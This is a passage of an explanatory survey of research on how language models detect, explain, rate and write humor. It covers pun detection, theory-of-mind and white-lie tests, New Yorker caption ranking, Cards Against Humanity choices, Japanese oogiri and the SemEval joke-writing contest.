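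Some of these answers were made up. One treated "wyvern" as a play on "wizen," meaning to shrivel, though nothing in the sentence about fairy tales relates to shriveling. Others look more like attempts to restore the joke. Given "German sausage jokes are just the sausage," GPT-4o paired "the sausage" with "the wurst," which was evidently the original punchline. A friend who hears someone botch a punchline does much the same, which takes some sense of what the speaker was trying to say. "Yes" was still the wrong answer, because the instructions defined a pun and said that the context must support both meanings.

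The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often GPT-4o rejected the sound-alikes. With no definition of a pun, it correctly rejected only 9 percent. A definition and six examples raised this to 12.5 percent, and requiring it to name the two words involved raised it to 32.5 percent. Its recognition of real puns fell only from 99 to 93 percent. GPT-4o could therefore check a pun better than its quick answers suggested, but it often didn't unless the format required it.

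### Why the models saw puns that weren't there

Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest several causes. The models may match sentences to familiar pun patterns, they may tend to agree with what a user's question seems to imply, and splitting text into tokens may hide how words are spelled and pronounced.

Each of these explains only part of the results. At most 19 of the 200 puns in PunBreak use one of the six templates, so the models must also have responded to a looser resemblance or remembered the particular pun. Agreeableness might lead a model to say "yes" in doubtful cases, but a model that always agreed wouldn't have rejected 99 percent of random sentences. Tokens could help explain why the sound-alikes were hardest, but not why GPT-4o accepted more than 40 percent of the sentences that ended in an unrelated word like "tick."

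No published rerun of PunBreak on newer models seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from *I See What You Did There* (2026), which tested models on puns that combine text with a picture. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all tended to see puns where there were none, and in most of the detection tests they correctly rejected fewer than 38 percent of the non-puns. As with PunBreak, they rejected more non-puns when they had to explain the supposed pun, but they recognized slightly fewer real ones. The tendency therefore persisted for at least one generation after GPT-4o, although these are no longer the newest models either.

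### Removing the funny part of a picture

Edited pictures allow a fairer comparison, because people have rated both versions. For *HumorDB*, Jain, Feitosa and Kreiman (2024) took 1,271 funny images and removed or replaced whatever made each one funny. In one image, surgeons appear to have cut a cell phone out of a patient's hand, and in the edited version the phone is gone. Each image got only six to eight ratings. For this pair, about 83 percent of raters (probably five of six) found the original funny, and about 86 percent (probably six of seven) did not find the edited version funny.

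People rated the original as funnier in 86 percent of the pairs, so a careful attempt to remove the humor didn't clearly work in about one pair in seven. Some of the changes in PunBreak may have failed too, since the researchers decided for themselves that each one had ruined the pun.

The models did better than chance but worse than people at judging whether single images were funny. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about 10 percent when Jain and colleagues left out the edited images. They suspect that GPT-4o had seen many of the originals online. But the remaining images were mostly funny, so a bias toward answering "funny" could produce the same gain.

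GPT-4o's judgments changed with some of the edits. It judged a picture funny when a snowboarder seemed to be stepping onto the moon, but not when the moon was removed. It gave both versions of a cartoon of an operation 8 out of 10, although only 14 percent of people found the edited version funny. It explained that version by describing a surgeon tossing the patient's organs like a basketball to a colleague with a plate. Human raters gave GPT-4o's explanations an average of 3.9 out of 5 for identifying why an image was funny, so a model can evidently score well for explaining jokes and still explain one that most people don't see.

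### Irony, hints and faux pas

A pun works through its words, but to test whether a model grasps intentions, researchers have to vary what the speaker knows or wants. Psychologists have long done this with short stories. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave several such tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and compared each model with about 50 people per test. They tested the models in 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the follow-up experiments remain among the most careful in this field.

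GPT-4 did slightly better than people at recognizing irony and understanding hints, such as when a friend beside a closed window says it's a bit hot. GPT-3.5 recognized sincere remarks perfectly but missed some ironic ones, and Llama 2 made mistakes with both. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that this study is often criticized because GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the irony test was the only test in the set that wasn't public, and GPT-4 did about as well on newly written hints as on the published ones.

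GPT-4 did poorly only on faux pas, remarks that someone makes without realizing they will hurt. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The test's key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually replied that it couldn't tell from the story. What the speaker knows also often determines whether a remark is a joke. If Lisa had helped choose the curtains, calling them horrible could be friendly teasing.

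Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to work out what Lisa knew. It might have identified several possibilities but been unable to rank them. Or it might have found the most likely answer but been too cautious to commit to it. They tested these explanations by asking GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every story right, which supports the third explanation.

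However, "she didn't know" was the right answer every time on the original faux pas test, so a model that always assumed ignorance would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories and gave them to 900 people as well as the models. Each story had three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know the awkward fact, suggested that they did, or gave no sign either way. GPT-4's answers shifted with the version, as people's did, though it said it was unsure more often in the neutral version (42 of 90 cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people). Llama 2 had beaten people on the original test, but mostly by assuming ignorance, since its answers to the new stories didn't differ between the neutral version and the one where the speaker knew.

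The answers to a simpler question are better evidence of how norms are understood. All the models and people had to judge whether anyone in the story had said something they shouldn't have. In the two versions without a faux pas, GPT-4 answered yes in 15 and 28 percent of cases, close to the human figures of 19 and 30 percent. Llama 2 answered yes every time. GPT-4 judged much the same remark differently when the situation changed, so it was not just reacting to rude words.

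GPT-4's caution with faux pas is the opposite of GPT-4o's eagerness with puns, so no single habit, such as agreeing with the user or avoiding commitment, can explain both. In both cases, though, a small change in the question produced a much better answer.

### White lies

An ironic speaker and a person telling a white lie both say something false, but the person telling the lie, usually to spare the listener's feelings, hopes the listener won't notice. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

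*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 conversations containing white lies. The conversations average about 33 turns, and characters leave and return, so some learn the truth while others hear only the lie. GPT-4o wrote the dialogue in stages from stories the researchers devised. The models had to say whether a statement was true, why the speaker made it, and which characters could tell it was a lie.

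Twelve people who answered a sample of the questions scored above 85 percent on every task. Even the best models answered fewer than half the questions correctly when they had to recognize both that a statement was false and why the speaker had made it. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were not consistently better than ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues also varied how openly the conversation revealed the truth. In some conversations, a character who claims to have a reservation tonight has admitted to someone else that there isn't one. In others, nobody states the truth, and a reader has to infer the lie from the character's wish to decline an invitation politely. DeepSeek-V3 correctly judged whether the statement was true in 79 percent of the first kind and 35 percent of the second, while GPT-4o fell from 79 to 61 percent. The models also did well on widely known falsehoods, such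 as telling a child that Santa is real, which they could recognize without following the conversation. They seem to have been better at spotting contradictions than at working out why someone would lie.

DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive 75 percent of the time from a list, but only 26 to 36 percent of the time when it had to supply the motive itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that the options gave the answer away. But they scored the free answers by matching each to the closest option on the list, so a correct answer in unexpected words might have counted as wrong.

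The results also seem inconsistent with those from 2023, when GPT-4 outscored people on the Strange Stories, the psychological test on which *TactfulToM* is based. Those stories are short, whereas the conversations in *TactfulToM* require a model to keep track of several people over dozens of turns. The newer models may have had trouble with white lies, or only with following the long conversations.

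### Do these tests measure theory of mind at all?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about whether models have a theory of mind partly because they mean different things by "having" one. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches them by the same kind of reasoning. A machine that had memorized a multiplication table would have learned to multiply only in the first sense, and it would fail when asked for a product that wasn't in the table.

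Hu and colleagues prefer the second meaning, which altered test items are meant to test. In one classic story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In the altered version the bag is transparent, but many models still said she would believe the label. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models on many such altered stories. Their scores fell, and the researchers concluded that the models were relying on shallow shortcuts. On a set of faux pas stories, the best model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer.

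The altered items are also imperfect tests. Strachan and colleagues tried changes of this kind on 757 people, who also failed on half of them, although Hu and colleagues note that models did significantly worse. Keller and Eisenmann describe a reply by Pi and others, who found that many of the models' errors disappeared once the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. Those models may have understood beliefs well enough but failed to infer that a person can see through the bag.

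Extra wording can also mislead a good reader. Hu and colleagues give the example of a story with the added detail that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. In ordinary conversation nobody would mention this without a reason, so a reader might infer that the label is Sam's only source of information. A model could then get the answer wrong by following Grice's maxims.

Repeated testing creates the opposite problem. If a company trains its model on the items it got wrong, the model's score will rise even if its way of solving them hasn't changed. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. Zangari and Marcuzzo have released PunBreak publicly, so a later model might reject "wyvern" only because it had seen the answer. A higher score would be convincing only on newly spoiled puns.

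For most uses of a chatbot, whether its answers reliably change in the right way when the situation changes matters more than whether it reasons like a person. By that standard, GPT-4's performance on the three-version stories is better evidence than its high irony score, because one fixed assumption couldn't have produced that performance. The pun results are good evidence that models often don't check whether a joke works, but weaker evidence that they are unable to.

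The same method would work well for irony. A researcher could keep the fisherman's remark about a productive day and change only whether his friend has looked in the bucket. A friend who hasn't looked can't get the joke. A model that called the remark ironic in both cases without noticing this would have recognized the irony but missed the common ground it depends on.

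## Whether models find the same things funny as people do

An explanation of a joke can be right or wrong for everyone, but a choice of the funniest joke can only be right for a particular audience. For example, it is a fact about the story whether the fisherman's friend has looked in the bucket, but listeners may disagree about how funny the remark about a productive day is.

Researchers measure a model's taste by its humor alignment, which is how often the model and a given group of people pick the same joke as the funniest. A low score may mean that the model missed the jokes, that it understood them but preferred different ones, or that the people disagreed too much among themselves for a high score to be possible.

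### Five models play a card game

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players fill a blank in the sentence on a black card with a phrase from a white card, often a rude one. On the game's website, a visitor sees one black card and picks the funniest of ten white cards. Fettach and colleagues took records of these rounds from November 2023 to April 2025 and dropped those finished in under ten seconds or over two minutes. They then drew 4,947 rounds at random and gave each one twice, with the white cards reshuffled, to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They told the models that political incorrectness was fine and asked them to reply with only the chosen card.

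The models picked the player's card in 13 to 18 percent of rounds, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and Claude did best. A simple program that ignored the black card and picked whichever white card had the best record in other rounds scored 19.1 percent, and a statistical model trained on players' choices scored 19.8 percent.

Any two models picked the same card in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, so they agreed with each other more than with the players. When a model saw the same round again with the cards in a new order, it repeated its choice 50 to 63 percent of the time.

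Fettach and colleagues also had another language model label the white cards by topic. This table shows the percentage of picks that involved each topic (a card could have several):

| Topic | Players | GPT-5.2 | The other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily and gross-out humor | 21 | 24 | 31–40 |
| Sex | 24 | 15 | 29–38 |
| Politics and society | 14 | 6–8 | 6–8 |
| Identity and demographics | 10 | 3–5 | 3–5 |

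Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may steer models away from the kind of transgression that players enjoy. If so, it does this selectively, since four of the five models chose more sexual and bodily cards than the players did. The study may also understate the effect of such training, because the researchers dropped every round in which any model gave no answer. Gemini failed to answer 280 times, probably because of its content filter.

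All five models also favored certain positions in the list. DeepSeek preferred the third card, Grok the last, and Claude the early ones. A statistical model given only the topics and positions of the white cards, without the black card, correctly predicted 17 percent of GPT's picks and 36 percent of Grok's, so some of these choices seem to have had little to do with the joke.

The researchers conclude that topic and position together explain a substantial share of the agreement between models, but position is unlikely to have contributed. They compared one model's pick in the first shuffle with another model's pick in the second, so two models that both favored the third position would usually have picked different cards. Shared topic preferences are a better explanation.

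### The highest possible score

Fettach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how often players would agree with each other, because each round in the data records only one player's choice. This makes the 18 percent figure hard to interpret.

Suppose that in a typical round, 30 percent of players pick the most popular card, 15 percent the next, 10 percent each of three others, and 5 percent each of the remaining five. Someone who knew the audience perfectly and always picked its favorite would match the recorded player 30 percent of the time. But a second player from the same audience would match the first only 15.5 percent of the time (0.30² + 0.15² + 3 × 0.10² + 5 × 0.05²). If the real numbers were similar, the models would already agree with players about as often as players agree with each other.

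The finding that models agree more with each other than with people therefore shows that their tastes are similar, not that they are unusually far from any one person's. This similarity matters if people expect different companies' chatbots to offer different kinds of humor.

The popularity program's success is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a score of at least 19 percent is possible even without information about whether a card suits the sentence. But the program had a big advantage in its records of 84,110 other rounds on the same website. The models had no such records, and the prompt included nothing about the players except which game they were playing. The models evidently couldn't infer from the game's name which cards its fans like.

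An average could also hide the fact that a model shares one group's taste but not another's. Fettach and colleagues checked for this by gender, race, politics, country and other traits among the 824 players they could identify. They found no substantial differences, but they had too few players to detect small ones.

People can agree much more when the question is easier. In *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025), 11 people aged 20 to 30 marked each sentence of six stand-up comedy transcripts as funny or not, and they agreed 86.7 percent of the time on average. But noticing that a line is meant to be funny is a different task from choosing among ten lines that are all meant to be funny.

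### Ranking captions for a magazine's readers

The *New Yorker* contest gives a more reliable measure of what an audience finds funny, because so many readers rate the captions that many individual quirks average out. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) collected over 250 million ratings of more than 2.2 million captions from eight years of contests, with each rating marking a caption as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Researchers can make a test easier by choosing captions that are far apart in the resulting rankings, or harder by choosing captions that are close together.

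The ten-way version of the caption task in Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, looks especially difficult. A model reads a description of a cartoon and has to pick out the one top-ten caption from a set of ten, where the other nine ranked around 1,000th. GPT-4o scored highest, at 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When choosing between just two captions, one from each level, GPT-4o gets about 67 percent right.

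These two results are about equally good. Suppose a model scores each caption with some random error, and good captions score higher on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that picks the better of two captions 67 percent of the time will find the one good caption among ten about 23 percent of the time. The score on the ten-way test is lower mainly because there are more wrong captions to choose from.

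It also compared GPT-4o with OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through problems step by step. On a set of arithmetic problems, o3-mini scored 73 percent and GPT-4o scored 5.5 percent, but o3-mini scored only 16 percent on captions. Narad and colleagues found that training in math and code improved models' explanations of cartoons, so explaining a joke and predicting its popularity seem to depend on partly different abilities. However, o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, and both are now old.

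Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tried to find out what limited GPT-4o's performance. They first checked the model's descriptions of the cartoons and found mistakes in 89 of 379. One described a turtle facing a snake, when the cartoon showed two snakes, one swallowing a calf-like animal. Correcting the descriptions raised accuracy on pairs of captions from 70 to 73 percent.

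They then gave GPT-4o explanations of both captions written by o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A humor expert judged that over 85 percent of these explanations captured the joke, but GPT-4o's agreement with the crowd rose only to 76 percent. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71 percent.

The researchers then asked models to judge the captions as a particular kind of person. GPT-4o's accuracy on 200 pairs was 73.5 percent with no persona and 76.5 percent, or six more pairs, with the best of nine personas, a female lawyer. Its accuracy did not change when it played Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the creator of the contest.

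Finally, they trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, with the crowd's preference marked, and tested it on 100 other cartoons. They also asked five experts, including Mankoff, to pick the funnier caption in pairs from 50 of the test cartoons. The percentages that matched the crowd were:

| | Top 10 against about 1,000th | 30th–39th against 300th–309th |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
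| GPT-4o with the best prompt | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o after training | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Average of five experts | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Mankoff, the best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

The trained model did about as well as the experts, although 50 cartoons are too few to rank them precisely. The comparison also somewhat favors the model, which had learned to predict the crowd's choices, while the experts chose the caption they found funnier. The scoring counted an expert's disagreement with the crowd as an error, even if it only reflected the expert's own taste.

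### A missing skill or an unknown audience?

Before its extra training, GPT-4o may have lacked some ability needed to judge humor, or it may have lacked only information about whose taste to match. The training better supports the second explanation, because examples from 279 cartoons can't have added much to the model's knowledge of the world but could easily have conveyed what this crowd tends to like.

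They might also have taught it something cruder, such as which lengths or phrasings do well, since Hessel and colleagues' tests showed that wording alone helps predict a caption's success. But the trained GPT-4o scored 79.4 percent without o1-preview's explanations and 82.4 percent with them, so understanding the jokes seems to have helped a little.

Zhou and colleagues take the personas' failure as evidence that models don't understand the preferences of particular groups. But a persona such as "female lawyer" is a weak test, since few people could say which captions female lawyers prefer. Ordinary people aren't very good at predicting the crowd's preferences either. On the easier of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons between groups of captions, crowd workers were right about 61 percent of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 67 percent and one expert 94 percent. The untrained model seems to have lacked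 mainly an expert's knowledge of this audience, which most people lack too.

A richer description of the audience may help more. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose captions as simulated readers. Some readers had only a short demographic description, and others had a life story of several paragraphs written by a language model. The majority of simulated readers agreed with the real crowd in 29 of 49 contests with life stories and in 25 with short descriptions, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of simulated votes for the crowd's favorite, a more sensitive measure, rose from 52.0 percent with short descriptions to 59.8 percent with life stories. This is still far below what Zhou and colleagues achieved with real examples of the crowd's choices.

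Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, compared descriptions with examples directly, although the audience was another model. They used the family edition of the game and gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o a black card and two white cards at a time. They repeated each choice and reversed the order of the cards until they had 244 rounds on which the two models consistently preferred opposite cards. Claude then had to predict GPT-4o's choice in 147 of these rounds, with increasing amounts of help:

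- Asked only which card was funnier, Claude matched GPT-4o 0.7 percent of the time, as the design intended.
- Asked what an unnamed judge would prefer, it matched 19.0 percent.
- Told that the judge was GPT-4o, it matched 25.9 percent.
- Shown GPT-4o's choices in the other 97 rounds, it matched 72.8 percent.
- Shown GPT-4o's reasons for those choices too, it matched 82.3 percent.

Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, so Claude mostly followed its own taste even when it knew who the judge was. Examples helped it much more than the judge's name did.

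Winter and Lakhany compare this behavior to theory of mind, without claiming that Claude represents GPT-4o's mind. But Claude could have used an easier method. In every example, GPT-4o had chosen the card that Claude liked less, so Claude could have succeeded by always reversing its own preference. Including rounds on which the two models agreed would have made this strategy fail. The study also used only 32 white cards, which each appeared about six times on average in the examples, so Claude could have noted which ones GPT-4o usually liked. To rule this out, the test would need cards that weren't in the examples.

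### Japanese and Chinese audiences

If a model's taste in humor comes mainly from English text, it should match the taste of audiences elsewhere less well. Few studies test this directly, and research on humor in other languages more often tests whether models can recognize or explain jokes. For example, *Chumor 2.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) collects explanations of jokes from a Chinese forum, and *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Humor Detection and Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Epprecht, 2025) tests whether models can distinguish German and Japanese jokes from ordinary text. For Arabic, *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) finds few serious efforts to test cultural fit, and the tests it describes cover areas such as proverbs and dialects. No published study seems to compare models' taste in Arabic jokes with that of native speakers.

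The best evidence comes from Japan, where *oogiri* is a popular game of giving funny answers to a prompt. One prompt asks for a line from a taxi driver who has "awakened," and one answer has him offering to make the traffic jam disappear. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, took 200 prompts from two Japanese websites. For each prompt, they collected human answers that had received many, average and few votes. They added a serious answer by GPT-4.1 and a popular answer to some other prompt, which made no sense in its new place. Four native speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness, and so did three models. These were the average ratings:

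| Type of answer | Japanese raters | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Answer to another prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Across all the answers, the models' ratings had rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27 with people's ratings. Averages of four ratings are noisy, which would lower any correlation, but noise can't explain why the models rated the misplaced answers so highly. The models clearly distinguished jokes from serious answers but barely separated good jokes from bad ones. This resembles the pun experiments, in which models responded to the form of a joke whether or not it worked.

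The raters also scored each answer on qualities such as novelty and what the researchers call empathy, meaning how easily a reader can relate to the answer. People's funniness ratings were most closely related to empathy, and the models' to novelty. An answer to the wrong prompt is novel, so this could help explain the models' high ratings. None of this shows that the models have trouble with Japanese humor in particular, because Sakabe and colleagues did not run the same test in English, where the models might have rated answers just as highly.

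*Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results. The best models, such as GPT-5, came close to human performance at judging answers to 908 prompts. The prompts came from a website that hides vote counts until voting ends, and each had about 96 answers and 172 votes. GPT-5 is newer than the models Sakabe and colleagues tested, and the larger number of voters gives a more reliable measure of what people find funny. Models also did better when told what popular answers tend to have in common, and after further training on Japanese text.

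Murakami and colleagues compared the three answers with the most votes for each prompt to three with none. Popular answers were shorter and more often involved a shift in perspective or a double meaning. GPT-5 scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the theory of benign violation, and popular answers averaged 4.73, compared with 4.49 for unpopular ones. If GPT-5's scores are right, nearly all the answers were benign violations, even those with no votes. Knowing that a joke is a benign violation would then be little help in predicting whether an audience will like it best.

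The votes also show how divided an audience can be. The winning answer to a prompt received about 10 of the 172 votes on average, so even a model that always predicted the winner would disagree with most of the votes.

*MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understood memes from another culture, not how funny they found them. Americans supplied 621 memes with explanations and guessed how someone from another culture might misunderstand each one. Then 63 Chinese participants chose among three interpretations: the correct one, the misunderstanding the American had predicted, and a wrong one written by GPT-4. The participants chose correctly 58.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 75.4 percent on the same questions, and three smaller models scored between 53 and 69 percent.

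The Chinese participants chose GPT-4's wrong interpretation in 24.0 percent of cases and the misunderstanding Americans had predicted in 17.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that Americans are poor at predicting how Chinese readers will misread their memes. That may be true, but GPT-4 might just write more convincing wrong answers. The models made the same kind of mistake, and a Chinese upbringing can hardly be the reason.

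The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer as a native Chinese person. If it had adopted the participants' point of view, its score should have fallen toward 58.8 percent. It fell only to 72.3 percent, and to 72.7 percent when they told it to answer as an American. As with the caption personas, naming an audience did little to make the model respond like that audience.

### Whose taste should a model have?

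Every score in these studies depends on whose preference the researchers count as correct, and preferences differ even at a single magazine. People in Hessel and colleagues' tests agreed with the *New Yorker* crowd much more often than with the magazine's editors, so a model trained to match the crowd's preferences would sometimes disagree with the editors.

One option is to give a model a single sense of humor. Some preferences seem to be widely shared. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a joke-writing system from a research competition that chose among jokes using 17 features. Its developers found that people in several datasets consistently preferred clear punchlines and subverted expectations, while other features appealed only to particular communities. A stable taste also lets people get to know it, just as friends learn what makes each other laugh and this becomes part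 of their common ground. But any single taste will suit some people better than others, and models from different companies already have similar tastes.

Zhou and colleagues favor matching humor to each audience, and they want developers to collect preferences from many cultures, groups and individuals. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how well chatbots adapt to individual users, applies the same idea. A model gets the lowest marks for humor if it doesn't adapt to the user's preferences or if it jokes when that is clearly inappropriate. In the scoring guide's example, a user remarks that Amazon gives its employees free coffee but no free food, and the best reply builds on the user's sarcasm.

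The main practical objection is the cost of the data. Zhou and colleagues concede that it would be prohibitive for every group and every kind of creative work. Using a person's nationality or profession instead would be cheaper, but the persona experiments suggest that this works badly, and it risks stereotyping people. The *oogiri* votes also show that members of a group differ among themselves.

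A model could also ask people what they find funny. Researchers seem to have tested this very little, but Winter and Lakhany's results suggest that the model should ask for a few examples, with reasons, rather than a description of the person. Asking would be most useful across cultures, where guesses about what others will understand are least reliable. However, asking questions just before a joke would probably spoil it. A chatbot could instead try a mild joke and watch the response, much as people do with strangers. Arnett and colleagues propose recording listeners' reactions and speakers' attempts to recover from failed jokes, which would provide suitable data for training and testing this approach.

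In a private conversation, following the user's reactions seems the best of these options because the user is the only audience. It works less well when the user wants a joke for other people. Someone planning a speech for the church raffle might love a joke about the Hummer that would annoy half the congregation, and a model that had learned only the speaker's taste would recommend it.

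## How people rate jokes written by models

A model that writes a joke for a church raffle speech has to guess how the congregation will react. High audience ratings would seem to show that it can do this. Two early studies of ChatGPT appear to disagree about whether it can.

*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* recounts that Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and over 90 percent of them repeated the same 25 jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) compared ChatGPT's jokes with ones written by online crowd workers, and other crowd workers found ChatGPT's funnier, according to Kim and Chilton's *AI Humor Generation* (2025). Accounts differ on how ChatGPT compared with professionals. Kim and Chilton describe its jokes as not nearly as funny as published humor, but Undark's *AI Can Make You Laugh. But Can It Ever Be Truly Humorous?* (2025) reports that more than 200 readers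 rated AI-written headlines as comparable to a magazine's originals.

Jentzsch and Kersting counted how many different jokes ChatGPT told, while Gorenz and Schwarz's raters judged how funny single jokes were, so ChatGPT can be both repetitive and funny. It told each of its 25 most common jokes about 36 times on average, but a person who hears one of them once can't tell that it is repeated. Such common jokes are also likely to be old and improved over many retellings, so a model could earn good ratings just by reciting them. A joke has to be new for its good rating to be evidence that the model can write for an audience.

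### A contest for new jokes

*MWAHAHA* (2025), short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate," was a contest in SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems. Each system had to write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese that either related to a given news headline or contained two words that rarely occur together. In a separate part, systems wrote captions for short animated images.

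In practice, the main part used headlines almost exclusively. According to Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026), in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, 275 of the 300 test items in each language had only a headline, 24 had a headline and a word pair, and one had only a word pair. A model can't easily recite a whole joke in response to a fresh headline, but it can still fit the news into a stock format, so Šuppa and colleagues banned openings such as "Nothing says..." and "Turns out..." from their own entry.

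Voters saw two jokes written for the same item and chose the funnier one. Anyone on the internet could vote, except that Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, reminded the participants that they could not vote in the final round. The organizers also paid some voters. The MWAHAHA results page explains that they then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which looks for the set of ratings that best accounts for all the votes. On the usual scale, if systems A and B have ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B), the chance that A's joke wins is

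1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400)).

Two systems with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning a vote, and a system rated 100 points higher than its opponent has a 64 percent chance. The organizers estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the ratings on random resamples of the votes. A system's rank depended only on how many others were significantly better, so many systems could share first place.

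Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that 37 teams entered the final. The organizers had also entered a baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, and it tied for first place in every part of the contest. These are its ratings and those of two elaborate systems:

| | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
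| RAGthoven | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| lmfaoooo | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |

RAGthoven, the system that Šuppa and colleagues built, used theories of humor directly. Its model first had to name the two scripts it would combine and what would make the violation benign. It then wrote 12 candidates, criticized them and chose one. Its jokes statistically tied with the baseline in all three languages. Murakami and colleagues found that even unpopular *oogiri* answers fit the theory of benign violation well, so it isn't very surprising that the theory did little to improve the jokes.

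Entries in this contest could also lose a large lead between the trial and the final. In English, SemEval's *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) put an entry by Insa Abbas 186 points ahead of the baseline, enough to win about 74 percent of votes between the two. The system described in *SLPGFJWUInsa at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Abbas and Abdul Rauf, 2026) finished the final one point behind the baseline. The system may have changed between the two rounds, but the trial also counted only each participant's best-rated submission, which favors submissions whose ratings were high by chance.

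The competition seems to have included no human-written jokes. Castro and colleagues' summary mentions none, and the results page describes all the entrants as computer programs. The ratings therefore show which systems voters preferred, but not whether any was as funny as a person, or funny at all. IberLEF (2026), a Spanish-language competition with some of the same organizers, examines whether people can identify computer-generated humor.

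### Writing fifty jokes to keep one

The lmfaoooo system shared first place in English with eight others and in Chinese with seven. It worked in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 listed associations with the headline or words, expanded the list and combined the associations into 50 jokes. The method steered them toward less likely answers, to avoid stock jokes.
2. A program threw out jokes that broke the rules or nearly duplicated others.
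3. A language model compared the remaining jokes two at a time on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor.
4. A statistical model trained on people's past choices turned each comparison into a prediction of which joke people would prefer, and the overall winner became the entry.

*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* argues that current models can easily write many plausible jokes, and that the hard part is picking the one a given audience will like best. Its preference model predicted 83 percent of human choices based on Reddit votes, 64 percent of those made by paid raters, and 77 percent of those made on the team's own joke-rating website. When simply asked to pick the better joke, a language model matched only 41, 32 and 37 percent of these choices, respectively.

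Those last figures are strange, because guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time. If the language model really preferred the wrong joke 68 percent of the time, the developers could have reversed its answers and beaten their own preference model on the paid raters' choices. Perhaps the language model often declined to pick a winner and the scoring counted that as an error. Either way, the comparison is a poor measure of how much the preference model added.

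The preference model also did worse with unfamiliar audiences. After training on Reddit votes, it predicted the choices on the developers' website no better than chance (51 percent). After training on choices from the website, it predicted 61 percent of the choices in each of the other two sets. Contest entrants had no way to use the trial votes to learn the final voters' taste, so the developers had to rely on the choices from their website.

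This could explain why generating 50 candidates and choosing carefully among them did no better than a simple prompt. Having more jokes to choose from helps little if the system can't predict which one the audience will like. But the result would look the same if all 50 candidates were about equally funny, and then better selection wouldn't help. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could have people rate all the candidates for a sample of headlines. If people's favorites clearly beat the system's choices, selection is the problem.

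Zhou and colleagues successfully trained GPT-4o on *New Yorker* readers' choices, which gives the developers some support. But most audiences haven't left such a long record of what they find funny.

### Steps a comedian might take

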